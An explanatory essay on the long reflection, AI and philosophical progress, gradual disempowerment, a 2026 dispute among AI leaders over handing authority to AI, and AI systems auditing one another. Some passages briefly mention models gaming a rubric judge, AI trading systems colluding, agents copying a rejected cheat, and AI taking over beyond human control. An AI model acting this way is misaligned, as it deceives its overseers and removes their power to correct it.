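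Ord and MacAskill therefore propose a "long reflection". Once humanity had reduced the risk of destroying itself to an acceptable level, it would take time to work out what is valuable before doing anything enormous and irreversible with the universe's resources. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord expects most of life to carry on during this period, which he compares to the Renaissance. *For A Deep Reflection* supports the idea by arguing that biology and scarce resources limit our options today, while future people will face much larger choices.

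The entry *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long such reflection might take, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "perhaps… a million years". The upper figure is thousands of times the lower one, as we would expect for a task with no agreed way to tell when it is finished.

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objected that ordinary life is full of irreversible change. Many small choices add up within decades to changes that would be impractical to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People who grew up under it would get used to a static world of discussion. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could prolong it forever, causing the lock-in that the reflection was meant to avoid.

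One reply in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* is that Hanson has different values, because he can accept a future with very little of what people value now. That might explain why the reflection appeals to him less, but the objection doesn't depend on those values, because someone who cares a great deal about present values has just as much reason to fear a permanent world government.

The amount of control the reflection needs depends on what it forbids. A treaty against a few acts, such as sending self-copying probes to other stars, would be much less intrusive than a general ban on irreversible change. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and MacAskill accepts that a society would have to lock in some institutions to keep its other choices open. They therefore disagree less about a narrow treaty than Hanson's title suggests.

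*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could also damage the reflection itself, by weakening people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. This might happen partly because experiments and engineering expose bad reasoning. A society that gave them up to discuss values would lose most of the subjects in which it could discover its own mistakes.

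### Would AI advance philosophy as fast as technology?

The reflection could be much shorter if AI systems did most of the philosophy. But Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, warns in the 2019 essay *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that AI could speed up technology more than philosophy. People understand fairly well how science makes progress, but not how philosophy does, so they don't know how to train a machine to make philosophical progress. They could train one to imitate philosophers, but it might imitate their mistakes too.

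If AI made technology advance ten times as fast and philosophy twice as fast, a society that used to have fifty years to get used to a major invention would have five. In those five years it would do as much philosophy as it used to do in ten, so it would be less prepared for each invention even though it was doing more philosophy per year.

Progress up to late 2026 mostly fits this worry, since AI systems have advanced furthest in fields where a computer can check the answer. But developers are trying to extend this progress to other fields. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that researchers can reward models in these fields by giving an AI judge a written list of criteria. This might improve philosophical writing quite a lot. But the list would reflect its writers' current idea of good philosophy, and a model could learn to satisfy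 the list instead of getting closer to the truth.

*The Long (Self-)Correction* is more pessimistic and argues that people are too flawed to build very powerful technology yet. The main moral theories, based on consequences, duties or character, all have serious problems. People are also bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and they don't realize how bad they are. This overconfidence is especially troublesome because people who overrate their judgment will see little need to correct it before they build the technology.

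### Thinking that people cannot follow

AI systems might still find better answers to such questions, but people might be unable to understand why those answers are better. It would then be unclear whether the society had improved its thinking or was following the AI systems' advice instead of thinking.

People have long relied on knowledge they don't understand themselves, as with the Sumerian scribe's grain accounts. Marchal and colleagues point out that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on other people's expertise. But in a human society, somebody usually understands each subject, and other experts can question them. Marchal and colleagues fear that human review of AI systems' work will become obsolete, which would leave parts of a society's knowledge that no person could question.

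The economist Glen Weyl thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of democracies, religions and corporations, which can do what no individual can. Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* summarizes a talk in which Weyl gave the example of Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Nobody can teach every worker on an assembly line everything about making a car, but workers given carefully chosen information about the whole process could find ways to improve their own step. Perhaps people could remain part of a much more complex society in the same way, if they understood enough about their own part to notice problems and others acted on their reports.

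People would also need to know what others had noticed. Weyl calls this common knowledge, and illustrates it with "The Emperor's New Clothes", in which everyone can see that the emperor is naked but nobody knows that everyone else sees it too. A million people might each privately think an AI system had made the courts worse, but keep using it because they assumed they were alone. One of Weyl's suggestions is Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that shows where groups with different opinions agree.

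Marchal and colleagues want AI systems that people can prove wrong, and that keep to human norms of knowledge so that shared standards don't drift. But doctors before Louis also had norms, and an AI system that kept to them would have gone on recommending bleeding. A system free to change the norms might make them better or worse. A sensible compromise is to let AI systems propose new standards and let people decide whether to adopt them, but this works only while people can judge the proposals.

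People may also lose their say, regardless of how much they understand, if institutions stop needing their participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed people to take part. A government funded by taxes on people's work has to care whether they are healthy and willing to cooperate. If its revenue came mainly from taxes on AI profits, it would have less reason to care, even if people could still vote.

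Christiano objects to an AI takeover even if everyone survives it. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him describing AI systems that "call the shots" and that no person could stop. He considers this "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". On this view, people would lose something important even if the systems made better decisions than they did.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

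The heads of the main AI companies argued about this in public shortly after Christiano's lectures. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some of Anthropic's employees agreed that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that refusing would be irrational once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, and they compare handing over authority to driving less once self-driving cars are safer.

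Mills also listed past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

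Rivals had already spoken out against handing society over to AI, without naming Anthropic, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

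Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) explains that Amodei opposes AI governing society but thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases for AI to do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address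 his previous remarks on the topic.

All three say that people should stay in control, and they run companies or divisions that automate more and more work. It is still unclear where a task ends and government begins. Government could be handed over gradually, without any single step looking like a handover. For example, a benefits office might first use AI to check forms, then to decide cases, and then to draft the rules, because by then the AI would be best able to identify which cases go wrong.

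The comparison with self-driving cars works best where people can measure the results. They can count accidents and go back to driving themselves if accidents increase. No similar count could show whether an AI system had rewarded the right people in an economy. Amodei's remark about staying in charge despite worse decisions also implies that the quality of a decision isn't the only thing that matters. People may reasonably want to make some choices themselves, much as a country may want to govern itself even if another would govern it better.

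Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry have stopped treating this as a choice. In a Harvard lecture in October, he described a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which gives his own views, not necessarily OpenAI's. If he is right, the belief is itself dangerous, because people who expect to lose control have less reason to defend it.

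### AI systems that check one another

Evans and colleagues propose a way to keep people in charge of systems they can't inspect in detail. They argue that training a model on people's ratings is like a parent correcting a child, and that this can't work for billions of agents. They would instead rely on institutions, as human societies do. A court works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Agents could have similarly well-defined roles.

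Government AI systems with explicit values such as fairness and due process would check the AI systems used by companies and other branches of government, which would check them in return. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could examine whether the executive's risk assessments were constitutional. Without such systems, Evans and colleagues expect financial regulators to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to police AI trading systems that collude. People would keep some of the roles in this arrangement, and no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, would regulate itself.

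This design wouldn't require people to understand everything. A judge who knows little engineering can still learn a lot from two expert witnesses who challenge each other, and officials would know to look where two AI systems disagree.

The comparison with a court, though, understates how much it matters who fills the roles. If the auditor and the hiring algorithm run on the same model, they may share a prejudice and both miss it. The American founders expected each branch of government to defend its own power against the others, but an AI auditor has no power unless the law gives it some, and the company that supplies it could retrain it. The government would need to use auditors from several developers and prevent the companies they audit from altering them. It would also need to act on what they found, since agents in Vaid's experiments often copied a cheat that a reviewer had rejected.

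Officials could test part of this now by planting known faults in a hiring system, such as a hidden rule that lowers the scores of applicants over fifty, and counting how many an auditor finds. The count would measure how well the auditor applies the current definition of discrimination, but not whether that definition is right. So part of the answer to Evans and colleagues' question, "who audits the auditors", has to be the people who write the definition and the voters who can replace them.
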